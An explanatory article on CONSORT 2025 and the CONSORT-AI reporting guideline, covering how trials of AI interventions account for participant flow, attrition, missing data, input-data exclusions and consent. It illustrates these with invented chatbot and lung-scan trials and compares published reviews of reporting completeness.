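# CONSORT-AI and the reporting of participant flow, consent and attrition in trials of AI interventions

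## How a trial report accounts for its participants

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist and flow diagram for reporting the results of randomised trials. It first appeared in 1996, with revisions in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The current checklist has 30 items, from the report's title and abstract to the trial's limitations. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension, adds 14 items for trials in which the treatment being tested includes an AI system, such as a chatbot that questions patients or software that reads scans.

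Both lists concern what researchers disclose about a trial. They are not instructions for running one, and Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, warn against using the checklist as a quality score. A badly run trial can satisfy every item, as long as its authors describe the bad parts. There is some evidence that the checklist helps. A Cochrane review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, compared journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that do not. Authors in the endorsing journals reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely. That doesn't prove that endorsement caused the difference, as Hopewell and colleagues point out. (Journals with demanding editors may be the ones that endorse.)

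### What chance allocation does

In a randomised trial, participants are assigned to treatments by chance, and the resulting groups are called arms. Usually one arm gets the new treatment and the other, the control arm, gets usual care, a placebo or nothing.

If people chose their own trial arm, those who picked a chatbot might be younger or less ill than the others, and would then do better whether or not the chatbot helped. Random assignment has no connection with age or illness, so the arms start out alike, apart from chance differences, both in traits that the researchers measured and in traits that nobody thought of. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the long companion to the checklist, rank this similarity as usually the most important benefit of randomisation. Another benefit is that researchers can calculate how often chance alone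 would produce a difference as large as the one they see.

All of this holds at the moment of allocation, but people may later leave for reasons that depend on their arm. If a chatbot annoys the people who feel worst and they quit, those who remain in the chatbot arm will be healthier on average than the control arm, even if the chatbot has not helped anyone. Attrition is the loss of participants before anyone measures their outcome, and differential attrition is attrition that differs between the arms. Losing equal numbers from each arm does not rule out the problem, since one arm might lose people who recovered and the other might lose people who got worse.

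Trials normally lose some outcome data. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of trials in four leading general medical journals, where the median trial was missing outcomes for about 9% of participants. In palliative care trials, about 23% of the data on the main outcome were missing.

### The flow diagram, box by box

In an invented trial, researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps people with low mood. They allocate 100 people to the chatbot and 100 to usual care, and after eight weeks they count how many have improved. The AI arm gets the final questionnaire inside the chatbot, while the control arm gets it by email.

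The template in Hopewell, Chan and colleagues' *CONSORT 2025 Flow Diagram* (2025) starts with enrolment. The first box gives the number of people assessed for eligibility, say 300. A side box gives the number excluded, with separate lines for people who did not meet the criteria (60), declined to take part (40) or were left out for other reasons (none). These losses come before allocation, so they cannot make the arms unequal, but they do affect how far the result applies to other patients. If the 40 declined because they distrust chatbots, for example, the result may not apply to patients who share that distrust. Researchers often don't record these numbers, which Hopewell and colleagues regard as arguably less important than the later ones.

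Next comes the number randomised, 200. Any later percentage that leaves some of these people out needs an explanation.

The diagram then splits into one column per arm. The allocation box in each column lists how many people were allocated to the arm, how many received the treatment, and how many did not, with reasons. In the AI arm, 100 people get a link, 80 open the chatbot and 20 never do. If the authors count getting the link as receiving the treatment, the box shows that all 100 received it and leaves out the 20 who never opened the chatbot, so the text has to define what counts as receiving it.

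Follow-up has two lines, also with reasons. One is for people lost to follow-up for the primary outcome, the main result that the researchers set out to measure. The other is for people who discontinued the treatment. Someone can discontinue treatment without being lost to follow-up, for example by abandoning a chatbot in week two but still answering a questionnaire in week eight. In the invented trial, 10 people use the chatbot for a while and then stop answering altogether, so they belong on both lines. The 20 who never opened it never saw the final questionnaire, so they count as lost to follow-up too. That makes 30 losses in the AI arm, compared with 10 in the control arm.

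The last stage gives the number analysed for the primary outcome and the number excluded from the analysis. Here the researchers analyse 70 people in the AI arm and 90 in the control arm.

Checklist items 22a and 22b cover the counts in these boxes and the reasons for each loss. Under two items new in 2025, authors define who is in each analysis (21b) and explain how they handled missing data (21c). The revised item 26 covers the number of people analysed and the number with available data for every outcome. Hopewell and colleagues don't accept "protocol deviation" alone as a reason for excluding someone after randomisation, and want authors to report the nature of the deviation and the exact reason for the exclusion.

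### Five answers from one trial

In the AI arm, 42 of the 70 people measured improved (60%), compared with 45 of 90 (50%) in the control arm. This completer analysis, which covers only people who finished the treatment and gave an outcome, favours the chatbot by 10 percentage points.

That figure is right only if the missing people in each arm resemble the measured ones. Statisticians sort missing data into three categories. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guideline for trial protocols, also sets these out. Data are "missing completely at random" if the missing people do not differ systematically from the rest. They are "missing at random" if the missing people differ, but in ways that the recorded data account for, such as age; a statistical model can then correct for the difference. They are "not missing at random" if the loss depends on something unrecorded, such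 as the outcome itself. No test on the data can distinguish the last two categories.

An intention-to-treat analysis includes all randomised participants in the arms they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. This preserves the comparison that randomisation set up. But it needs outcomes for all 200 people, and the researchers have only 160, so they must fill in the other 40 by some rule. A common rule for yes/no outcomes is to count missing people as failures, which stop-smoking trials call "missing = smoking". Under this rule, 42 of 100 people improved in the AI arm and 45 of 100 in the control arm, so the control arm is now ahead by 3 percentage points.

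The rule penalises whichever arm has more missing people, so it is not always cautious. Had the control arm lost 30 people and the AI arm 10, it would have favoured the chatbot. Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data*, treated the rule as one case within a wider range of assumptions. In two smoking trials, with 489 and 1,758 participants, they found that the results differed considerably in size and statistical significance under quite extreme assumptions.

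A modified intention-to-treat analysis drops some randomised participants by a stated rule, such as those who never started. If the researchers drop the 20 people who never opened the chatbot and count the other missing people as failures, the AI arm has 42 improvements out of 80, or 52.5%. The control arm still has 45%, so the chatbot leads again, by 7.5 points. This comparison is flawed because the control arm also contains people who would have ignored a chatbot, and the researchers can't identify them because nobody in that arm was offered one.

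Hopewell and colleagues advise authors to avoid the label "modified intention-to-treat" and to define the group instead. In one trial report they quote, for example, the "modified" analysis left out anyone who was missing a measurement from either the start or week 36, whether or not they had followed the treatment.

| Analysis of the invented trial | AI arm | Control arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
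| Completers only | 42 of 70 (60%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | +10 |
| Everyone, missing counted as not improved | 42 of 100 (42%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | −3 |
| Same, without the 20 who never opened the chatbot | 42 of 80 (52.5%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | +7.5 |
| Worst case for the AI | 42 of 100 (42%) | 55 of 100 (55%) | −13 |
| Best case for the AI | 72 of 100 (72%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | +27 |

### Which effect the trial is after

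Part of the disagreement in that table is about which question to answer, rather than about the data. A clinic that plans to send the link to all its patients wants to know the effect of offering the chatbot, including to people who will ignore it, while a patient about to start wants to know the effect of using it.

An estimand is a precise statement of the effect that a trial aims to measure. The idea comes from drug regulation, and the standard text is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators. An estimand specifies the population, the treatments, the outcome, the summary measure and how to handle "intercurrent events". These are events after treatment begins that change what an outcome means or whether it exists. The usual example is stopping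 the treatment.

ICH lists five strategies, and most of them apply easily to the chatbot. Under a "treatment policy" strategy, researchers use everyone's outcome whether or not they stopped, which answers the clinic's question. Under a "composite" strategy, stopping counts as a failure. A "hypothetical" strategy concerns what the outcome would have been if nobody had stopped, and a "while on treatment" strategy concerns the outcome up to the point of stopping. The fifth, "principal stratum", concerns only people who would keep using the chatbot if allocated to it. It is the closest to the patient's question, but it is hard to estimate because, as in the modified analysis, researchers cannot identify the matching people in the control arm.

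Some experts consulted for CONSORT 2025 wanted estimands on the checklist, but there was no consensus to add them. Authors who use estimands should report them, but other authors need not.

### Bounds and tipping points

Researchers can also calculate worst-case bounds, the most that the missing people could change the result in either direction. If none of the 30 missing people in the AI arm improved and all 10 in the control arm did, the improvement rates would be 42% with the chatbot and 55% in the control arm, a 13-point advantage for the control. Under the opposite assumptions, the rates would be 72% and 45%, a 27-point advantage for the chatbot.

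The general formula is short. Let *d* be the difference among measured people, *m₁* and *m₀* the improvement rates among measured people in the treatment and control arms, and *π₁* and *π₀* the shares missing. Then:

- lowest effect = *d* − [*π₁m₁* + *π₀*(1 − *m₀*)] = 0.10 − (0.18 + 0.05) = −0.13
- highest effect = *d* + [*π₁*(1 − *m₁*) + *π₀m₀*] = 0.10 + (0.12 + 0.05) = +0.27

The distance between the two bounds is always *π₁* + *π₀*, here 40 points, whatever the size of the trial. A conventional 95% confidence interval around the 10-point completer result runs from about −5 to +25. With a thousand times as many participants, the interval would shrink to half a point either side of that result, but the bounds would not move.

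Bounds this wide are often inconclusive. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example with about 21% of outcomes missing. The true effect is 17 points, the analysis of measured people gives 13.5, and the bounds run from −7 to +35. The paper narrows the bounds by assuming that only some of the losses are informative, meaning related to the outcome, while the rest have unrelated causes, such as moving house. In the chatbot trial, if at most half of the losses in each arm are informative, the bounds narrow to −1.5 and +18.5. The lower bound reaches zero when the assumed maximum share is about 43%.

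That last number is a tipping point. In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst works out how different the missing people would have to be for the effect to vanish, then judges whether that is believable. In the simplest version, the analyst assumes that the 10 missing people in the control arm improved at the same 50% rate as the others there. The AI arm then needs 50 improvements to match the control arm. It has 42, so 8 of its 30 missing people, or 27%, would need to have improved. If their true rate was higher, the chatbot helped. Measured people in the AI arm improved at a rate of 60%, so the missing ones would have to do less than half as well for the effect to vanish.

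The assumption about the control arm can vary too. If none of its missing people improved, the tipping point in the AI arm falls to 10%, and if all of them did, it rises to 43%. Researchers use a similar method for scores instead of yes/no outcomes. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes filling in the missing values from a model, then adding a penalty to those values and increasing it until the conclusion changes. The penalty needed depends on whether a changed conclusion means that the result is no longer statistically significant or that the estimated effect is zero. In a simulated example in *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* (PROM stands for patient-reported outcome measure), the result lost statistical significance at a penalty of about 4.7 points, and the estimated effect reached zero at 7.2.

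*Clinical effectiveness of a digitally delivered balance program for older adults* (2026) reports a non-randomised study that did not involve AI. There were 56 non-completers in the programme group and 32 in the comparison group. Among the 599 people with complete data, the programme group had a 36% lower rate of falls. When the researchers assigned every programme dropout the worst possible outcome, the programme group's rate was 2.86 times the comparison group's. A tipping-point analysis was more informative. It showed that the benefit would hold unless dropouts averaged two or more falls each, compared with 0.6 among the people who stayed, and the researchers judged such a high average implausible.

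### Not starting, not finishing, not answering

The 27% tipping point is calculated as if the 30 missing people in the AI arm were one group, but 20 are non-starters, who never used the chatbot, and 10 are non-completers, who began and stopped. All 30 gave no outcome, a third kind of loss that can also happen to someone who used the chatbot to the end.

Separating the 20 non-starters from the 10 non-completers helps a reader make reasonable assumptions about their outcomes. The non-starters never opened the chatbot, so they probably did about as well as similar people on usual care. If half of them improved, the AI arm has 52 improvements and stays ahead even if none of the non-completers improved. If non-starters tend to be more severely ill and only 5 of the 20 improved, 3 of the 10 non-completers must have improved for the arms to be equal. Readers can debate these assumptions, but if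 a report gives only "30 lost to follow-up", they cannot tell whether people didn't want the chatbot, tried it and disliked it, or never got a working questionnaire.

ICH distinguishes stopping treatment from leaving the study. Stopping treatment is an event for the estimand to address, while leaving the study produces missing data. ICH also notes that better records may show that a patient listed as "loss to follow-up" stopped because the treatment wasn't working. Item 24a of CONSORT 2025, also new, covers whether participants adhered to the treatment. Authors have reported adherence poorly. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 100 trial reports in leading general medical journals, in which only 38% of trials of short-term treatments and 11% of trials of long-term ones adequately reported who started treatment and how much they completed.

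Researchers can also measure the outcome in people who have stopped a treatment. If the researchers had emailed the final questionnaire to everyone in the AI arm, and the 20 non-starters had answered it, the arm would have had 10 missing people instead of 30, and the worst-case bounds would have been 20 points apart instead of 40.

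## What CONSORT-AI asks and where it places exclusions

In a trial of software that reads scans, a patient can attend every appointment and still be missing from the results because the scan was too blurred for the software to use. CONSORT-AI includes a rule for reporting such cases. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) set out this rule and explained all 14 items in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*.

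### How the guideline was made

The CONSORT-AI developers had few trials to learn from. In May 2019 they searched the main US trial registry and found 316 trials of AI, of which 62 had finished and seven had published results. They drew up 29 candidate items from these trials, an earlier review of image-reading software, and advice from outside experts.

They then ran a Delphi survey, in which a panel of experts votes in repeated rounds. They invited 169 people, including doctors, statisticians, computer scientists, journal editors, regulators and patients. Of these, 103 replied in the first round, and 91 of those replied again in the second. Respondents rated each item from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant "important and critical", and proposed 12 further items.

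In January 2020, 31 of the respondents met in Birmingham for two days, went through all 41 items and voted on each by anonymous keypad. An item needed 80% of the vote to be included. After some merging and splitting, 14 items were included. A pilot with 34 people then led only to changes in wording.

Item 5(iii), which covers poor or missing input data, got 77% in the first vote. If all 31 people voted, that was 24 votes, one short of the 25 it needed. After a long discussion and some rewording, the group agreed unanimously to vote again, and the item passed with 97% (30 of 31 votes).

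These votes record what the experts thought important. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the group often had no completed trials to check its judgement against. The developers accepted this because they wanted to deal with poor reporting before AI trials became common.

### The 14 items

CONSORT-AI uses the item numbers of CONSORT 2010. For example, item 5 covers the interventions, and 5(iii) is the third AI addition to it.

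Some items identify the kind of trial being reported. In the title or abstract, authors state that the intervention involves AI, what type of model it is (1a,b(i)), and what the AI is for (1a,b(ii)). In the introduction, they explain where the AI fits into patients' care and who its intended users are (2a(i)). The same software could replace a doctor's decision, inform it, or settle a disagreement between two doctors, and a good result in one role might not carry over to the others.

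CONSORT-AI asks authors to give the AI system's version and describe any change of version during the trial (5(i)). It also asks them to describe the equipment and set-up that each site needed, including any retraining of the model on local data (4b), and to state whether and how others can access the AI or its code (25).

Four items concern who and what went into the trial. CONSORT-AI asks for the eligibility criteria for participants (4a(i)) and, separately, for the input data (4a(ii)), which are whatever the system needs in order to work, such as a mammogram or the blood results in a patient's record. It also asks how the researchers acquired, selected and processed the data (5(ii)) and how they handled poor or unavailable data (5(iii)). Item 5(iii) covers the amount of missing data, how the researchers identified the problem, any minimum standard, and any change to the care of patients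 whose data fell short.

Under CONSORT-AI, authors also describe any human part in handling the inputs and the expertise it takes (5(iv)), such as an endoscopist choosing which video clips to feed to software that looks for polyps. They specify the output, which could be a diagnosis, a probability, an alarm or a direct action such as a change to a drug infusion (5(v)), and explain how it affected care (5(vi)). If skin cancer software gives a percentage, the report should include the cut-off for acting on it, for example that doctors remove the lesion when the figure is above 80%.

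Finally, under item 19, authors report any analysis of the AI's errors and how they found those errors, or justify not having done an analysis. Safety came up repeatedly in the survey and at the meeting. One worry was that imperceptibly small changes to an image can alter the software's diagnosis.

Meeting participants also discussed systems that keep learning from new data while in use, but left them out of the guideline because there were no tangible examples in healthcare at the time.

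### Excluding people and excluding data

Item 4a(i) covers the eligibility criteria for participants, as in any other trial. These might include an age range, a diagnosis or, in an example from Liu and colleagues, the ability to lie flat for a CT scan. Item 4a(ii) covers requirements on the data, such as image resolution or file format, and authors also state who checked them, when and how. A patient can meet the participant criteria but fail the data criteria, for example if they lie flat as required but the software can't use their scan.

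Where a patient with an unusable scan appears in the flow diagram depends on when the scan is taken and checked. If researchers check it before randomisation, the patient is excluded from enrolment, goes into the side box at the top of the diagram and never joins an arm. If the scan comes after randomisation, the patient already has an arm, and removing them is an exclusion from the analysis. Authors report these later exclusions separately for each arm, with reasons, under item 13b of CONSORT 2010 (22b in the 2025 version).

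This rule covers where to report an exclusion, not whether the exclusion is justified. Unlike someone who has stopped answering emails, a patient with an unusable scan is still being treated by the hospital, so the researchers can usually find out what happened to them. Leaving such patients out of the analysis is therefore the researchers' choice.

### One scan trial run two ways

Suppose a hospital tests software that looks for lung cancer on chest scans, and the outcome is whether patients get a correct diagnosis within 30 days. Of the 1,000 patients, 100 are too breathless to hold still, so their scans are blurred. Suppose also that the software has no effect. In both arms, 80% of patients with clear scans and 40% of those with blurred scans get a correct diagnosis in time.

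If the hospital scans everyone first, the researchers can exclude the 100 patients with blurred scans and randomise the other 900. Each arm has 450 people, of whom 360 get a timely diagnosis. The trial correctly finds no effect, and the diagram shows that the result applies only to people who can hold still during a scan.

Now suppose the researchers randomise all 1,000 patients before scanning them, which leaves 50 blurred scans in each arm. The software rejects the blurred scans in the AI arm, and the researchers drop those patients. In the control arm, radiologists read every scan, blurred or not, so nobody is dropped. The AI arm still has 360 timely diagnoses out of 450, or 80%. The control arm has 380 out of 500, or 76%, because it still includes the breathless patients. The software therefore appears to raise the rate of timely diagnosis by 4 percentage points, even though it has no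 effect.

| How the researchers treat blurred scans | AI arm | Control arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them before randomisation | 360 of 450 (80%) | 360 of 450 (80%) | 0 |
| Drop them after randomisation, AI arm only | 360 of 450 (80%) | 380 of 500 (76%) | +4 |
| Drop them after randomisation, both arms | 360 of 450 (80%) | 360 of 450 (80%) | 0 |
| Keep everyone | 380 of 500 (76%) | 380 of 500 (76%) | 0 |

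The same thing happens when the software works. If it raises the rate among patients with clear scans from 80% to 86%, the full arms differ by 5.4 points. Excluding patients with blurred scans from both arms gives a difference of 6 points, and excluding them only from the AI arm gives 10.

The last two rows of the table are different estimands. A hospital that will also get blurred scans needs the estimand that includes everyone, while a developer may care only about scans the software can read. Dropping the blurred scans from both arms requires running the same quality check on the control arm's scans. Liu and colleagues come close to this point when they recommend that authors report poor-quality data equally for the control arm, where relevant.

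### Unusable data in published studies

The example assumes that patients with unusable scans differ from the rest. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* gives some support for this, though it was not a randomised trial. It tested software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Patients with ungradable photographs averaged 62.7 years old, compared with 59.3 for the whole sample.

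The same study shows why authors need to report who judged the quality. The software did not flag a single image as poor, while human checkers judged 68 of them (18.6%) ungradable. With all the images included, the software caught 14 of 19 cases of eye disease, or 74%. Without the poor ones, it caught 12 of 15, or 80%. (With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance.)

Software can also reject images that a human reader would accept. *Multicenter validation study for automated left ventricular ejection fraction assessment*, also not a randomised trial, tested a handheld ultrasound device that measures how well the heart pumps. Version 2.0 of its software rejected images from eight patients, and version 3.0 rejected images from 31. A human reader had rated the rejected images as good, and the researchers could not tell why the software rejected them. If a similar update were installed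 during a trial, exclusions from the AI arm could rise sharply with no change in the patients. A reader would need both the version history (item 5(i)) and the count of unusable inputs (item 5(iii)) to explain the rise.

For participant flow, the number of people affected by poor data also matters, not just the number of poor recordings. SAFER is a research programme in which people record their own electrocardiograms (ECGs, traces of the heart's electrical activity) to screen for an irregular heartbeat. *Telephone training to improve ECG quality in remote screening for atrial fibrillation* reports that 13,741 participants made 1,127,264 recordings, and that an algorithm tagged 3.7% of them as poor. That percentage doesn't show how many people were affected, because the poor recordings could be spread across all participants or come from a few people with almost no usable recordings. The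 SAFER researchers did set a threshold per person. Anyone with at least 25% poor recordings at some point during days 4 to 10 qualified for a training call to help them make better ones.

A large randomised trial in Taiwan shows how the rule applies when the data always come after allocation. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested software that reads an ECG and warns the doctor if the heart may be pumping weakly. They followed the CONSORT-AI checklist and, before the trial started, divided the hospital's medical record numbers between the arms, so future patients were assigned to an arm before they had an ECG. Excluding a patient for an unreadable ECG would therefore mean removing them from the analysis after allocation.

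The design also protects against excluding patients from only one arm, as in the lung scan example. The software analysed ECGs in both arms, and only the doctors in the AI arm saw its warnings, so the same ECG quality standard could apply to both arms. Doctors newly diagnosed a weak heart in 1.5% of the AI arm and 1.1% of the control arm. But the abstract gives 6,840 and 6,791 as the numbers randomised, and the final analysis has the same numbers. These totals don't show whether the software failed on any ECGs, so authors need to report such failures on a separate line.

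### When patients write the input themselves

When CONSORT-AI was published in 2020, the typical input to an AI intervention was a scan or a blood result. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, reviewed 74 reports of trials of generative AI, nearly all of them involving chatbots or other systems built on large language models. None of the 72 reports to which item 5(iii) applied covered it fully. Ko and colleagues think the item itself is part of the problem, because CONSORT-AI's three items on input data (4a(ii), 5(ii) and 5(iii)) suit data that exist before a trial begins. A chatbot's input is created during the conversation. Researchers can set a minimum image resolution before a trial, but defining a poor-quality patient message in advance is much harder.

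Almost every input problem in a chatbot trial arises after randomisation, so it can affect participant flow. If a patient types two vague sentences and leaves, this could be unavailable input data under item 5(iii) or discontinued treatment under item 13b. CONSORT-AI has no rule for choosing between them. Reporting it only as a data problem would hide a dropout, so it is safer to count the person in the flow diagram and describe the missing text in the methods.

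Ko and colleagues would keep but revise the input items. Authors would state which language the system accepts, how long a message can be, what clinical details it must contain and what people must not type in. Authors who let people write whatever they liked would say so and acknowledge the consequences. Ko and colleagues also extend "unavailable" data to cover information that people should not submit, such as identifiable health information typed into a public chatbot.

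Ko and colleagues have a similar complaint about item 5(i), which asks for the version. Several models that behave differently share the name "GPT-4". The same model can also give different answers through a public website than through a direct connection for programmers, since the website may add hidden instructions or tools. Answers also depend on settings such as "temperature", which controls how random the output is. They cite a simulation in which researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o four emergency cases at different temperatures. When it had the findings of the physical examination, its leading diagnosis was right every time at the lowest temperature and 89.4% of the time at the highest. The average number of different diagnoses rose from 4.5 to about 26. A report of a chatbot trial can therefore give the version, as item 5(i) requires, and still leave readers unable to tell what the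 participants used.

### Consent, refusal and use

None of the 14 items covers what participants were told about the AI, how many declined because of it, how many never used it or how many stopped midway. The core CONSORT checklist covers some of this.

CONSORT-AI gives the least coverage to what people were told. None of the 30 items in CONSORT 2025 is on informed consent. The closest are its item 20a, on who knew which treatment each person was getting, and CONSORT-AI's item 5(iv), which includes any training that users received. Authors can therefore complete both checklists without revealing whether patients knew that an AI was involved or what would happen to what they typed. In the Taiwanese ECG trial, Tsai and colleagues asked the attending doctors for consent and left out those who refused, but did not ask the patients. They reported this and gave reasons, including the minimal risk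 to patients, but neither checklist required them to.

The flow diagram has a line for refusals, but authors don't have to break it down by reason, because item 22b requires reasons only from randomisation onwards. Readers therefore can't tell whether people refused because they distrust AI or because they were too busy.

The core CONSORT 2025 checklist covers use of the intervention better than CONSORT-AI does, through the flow diagram's counts and item 24a on adherence. But authors who worked from the 2010 checklist and CONSORT-AI had no separate item on adherence.

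These omissions make sense for the medical AI of 2020, most of which detected disease, made diagnoses or sorted patients by urgency. When software processes a patient's scan, the patient does not start or stop using it. Liu and colleagues wrote that as applications of "AI as therapy" emerged, it would be important to keep evaluating the guideline against them. In the review by Ko and colleagues, patients or other laypeople were the users in 38 of the 74 reports.

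### Old numbers on a new checklist

Hopewell and colleagues want authors to stop using the 2010 checklist but to keep using the existing extensions until these are aligned with the 2025 version. CONSORT-AI is not among the extensions they name, but they list those only as examples, so the omission doesn't mean it has been withdrawn. For now, reports of AI trials should combine the 2025 core checklist with an extension whose item numbers refer to the 2010 checklist.

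Most of those numbers now lead to the wrong place:

| Subject | Number in CONSORT 2010 and CONSORT-AI | Number in CONSORT 2025 | What the old number now covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 1a, 1b | 1a, 1b | The same |
| Background | 2a | 6 | Trial registration |
| Eligibility of participants | 4a | 12a | Data sharing |
| Trial setting | 4b | 11 | Data sharing |
| Intervention | 5 | 13 | Funding and conflicts of interest |
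| Losses and exclusions after randomisation | 13b | 22b | Intervention and comparator |
| Harms | 19 | 27 | Access to the allocation sequence |
| Funding | 25 | 5a | Baseline data |

The mismatch is mostly a nuisance, since an editor can match the items by subject, but in one case the new structure is an improvement. CONSORT-AI attached its item on access to the AI and its code to the old item on funding because the old checklist had no better place for it. It would fit more naturally under CONSORT 2025's item on sharing data, code and other materials.

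An official update to CONSORT-AI does not seem close. Developers of reporting guidelines can register their plans with the EQUATOR Network, but in April 2026 its list *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* had no entry for a new CONSORT-AI. The list is not a perfect guide, as it still included the core CONSORT update published a year earlier. But in late October 2026 Ko and colleagues were still calling for an extension for generative AI, and said it had yet to go through a formal consensus process.

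The list did include a new extension, registered on 1 April 2026, for decentralised trials, in which researchers recruit people, obtain consent, deliver treatment or collect data remotely. Many trials of health apps work this way, so the extension might cover some of what CONSORT-AI leaves out, such as how people gave consent online. Its developers have so far published only a plan.

Anyone proposing another AI extension will also have to fill in a form explaining why it is needed. Moher, Boutron and colleagues, in *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials*, explain that this now applies to any new extension and that the group in charge of CONSORT plans to reduce the number of extensions. They cite an audit that found 262 reporting guidelines in the EQUATOR library, and they worry that so many add to authors' confusion and workload. The group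 also plans to contact the developers of existing extensions about updating them. AI has added to the number of guidelines, and *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* counts 27 AI-specific guidelines and checklists from 2020 to 2025.

AI items could be added to the core CONSORT checklist instead of a separate document. CONSORT 2025 did this with some items from the extensions on harms, outcomes and non-drug treatments. But the version of an algorithm matters only in AI trials, so it is a weaker candidate for a list that every trial must follow than questions about who used the treatment and for how long, which apply to almost any trial.

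### Guidelines for other kinds of study

CONSORT-AI covers reports of finished randomised trials, and SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols researchers write before a trial starts. Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020) developed SPIRIT-AI through the same survey and meeting as CONSORT-AI, and published it in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. SPIRIT-AI's 15 items largely mirror those of CONSORT-AI, with an extra one on existing evidence for the AI. If the protocol sets the minimum quality for input data, researchers can't quietly change that minimum after seeing the results.

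DECIDE-AI is for earlier work. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* places it at the stage of testing a tool before wider deployment. TRIPOD-LLM is for studies that develop, adapt or evaluate large language models. It covers the model's name, version and last training date, along with prompts and any fine-tuning, but is not specific to randomised trials. A report of a chatbot trial would still follow CONSORT and CONSORT-AI, and could use TRIPOD-LLM to describe the model.

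## How completely published AI trials follow CONSORT-AI

Several teams have checked published trials against CONSORT-AI, usually by having two people read each report and mark which items it covers. Two of these reviews seem to contradict each other. Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, checked 41 trials and found none that met every criterion. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials and found a median score of 90%.

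Plana and colleagues searched for trials up to October 2021. Of the 41 reports they reviewed, 38 (93%) had no assessment of poor or missing input data, 38 had no analysis of the AI's errors, and 37 had no statement on whether others could get the code. Some teams may have dealt with bad data without reporting it. CONSORT-AI came out in September 2020, when most of these trials were already in print or under review, so the review mostly measures what authors reported before anyone had asked them for these details.

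Martindale and colleagues searched in September 2022 and excluded trials submitted before CONSORT-AI appeared. The most common intervention, in 13 trials, was software that points out suspicious tissue during endoscopy. Seven trials tested chatbots. The reviewers scored the 14 AI items and the 37 items of CONSORT 2010, and the 90% covers all 51. The median for the AI items alone was 86%. The lowest-scoring AI item was the algorithm version, at 20%. Access to the AI or its code scored 42%, handling of poor input data 63% and eligibility criteria for input data 74%.

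### Why the two results are so far apart

No trial in Plana's review met every criterion, but that is a harsher summary than a median. Only 6 of the 65 trials in Martindale's review got full marks on the AI items. The gap between the reviews remains when similar thresholds are used. In Plana's review, 13 of 41 trials (32%) met at least 8 of 11 criteria. In Martindale's, 61 of 65 (94%) met at least 10 of 14, which is nearly the same proportion of the list.

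Plana and colleagues scored only 11 items because they left out the two on the title and abstract and the one on eligibility criteria for participants. The trials Martindale reviewed did well on these three, scoring 89%, 100% and 98%. Leaving them out lowers Martindale's average across items from 82% to 79%, so the omission explains little of the difference between the two reviews' results.

The scoring rule matters more, because the same reports can get very different compliance figures under different rules. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if the trial report covered it or if it did not apply to the trial. Suppose reviewers check 10 trials for the item on poor input data. Two reports cover it, three should but don't, and for the other five the reviewers decide it does not apply. Under Martindale's rule, 7 of 10 trials comply, or 70%. If the reviewers leave out the five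 where it does not apply, the figure is 2 of 5, or 40%. If they can only answer yes or no, and answer no for those five, it is 2 of 10, or 20%.

Martindale's figure of 63% for poor input data (41 of 65 trials) combines trials that reported the item with trials marked "not applicable". The reviewers found the item hard to apply to endoscopy software, which often discards unusable images by design. If they marked all 13 endoscopy trials "not applicable", then 28 of the other 52 trials (54%) reported the item. To get down to the 7% in Plana's review, they would have had to mark about 39 trials that way, which seems too many. Counting "not applicable" as reported inflates the score, but it probably doesn't account for the whole difference between the two reviews.

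Some of the remaining difference may be real improvement, since the trialists in Martindale's review could have read the guideline and most of those in Plana's could not. A few trials are in both reviews, including a Danish test of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, so the comparison is not clean. Some of the difference may also come from judgement in scoring. One of the two people who scored the AI items for Martindale's review was Xiaoxuan Liu, the first author of CONSORT-AI. That should help with interpreting the items correctly, though people who grade the uptake of their own guideline have some stake in the result. The team also relaxed one item by not requiring the abstract to name the type of AI model.

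### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Later reviews mostly report lower scores. Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, scored each item only yes or no and found that 19 trials reported 65% of the AI items. Ko and colleagues, whose review covers generative AI trials up to April 2026, left out items that did not apply.

| What authors should report | Martindale and colleagues (65 trials) | Zhong and colleagues (19 trials) | Ko and colleagues (74 reports) |
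|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the AI | 100% | 79% | 95% |
| How researchers obtained the input data | 97% | 68% | 12% |
| Analysis of the AI's errors | 77% | 11% | 36% |
| Eligibility criteria for input data | 74% | 26% | 4% |
| Handling of poor or missing input data | 63% | 11% | 0% |
| Access to the AI or its code | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| Version of the algorithm | 20% | 63% | 23% |

The reviews cover different kinds of trial and apply different standards, so the columns don't show a trend over time. Ko's standard is the strictest. The team broke each item into separate questions, eight of them for poor input data, and counted an item as reported only if the paper answered every question that applied. When they gave credit for partial answers, the score for how researchers obtained the data rose from 12% to 46%. The score for handling poor data rose only from 0% to 5%, so strict scoring doesn't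 explain why it was low.

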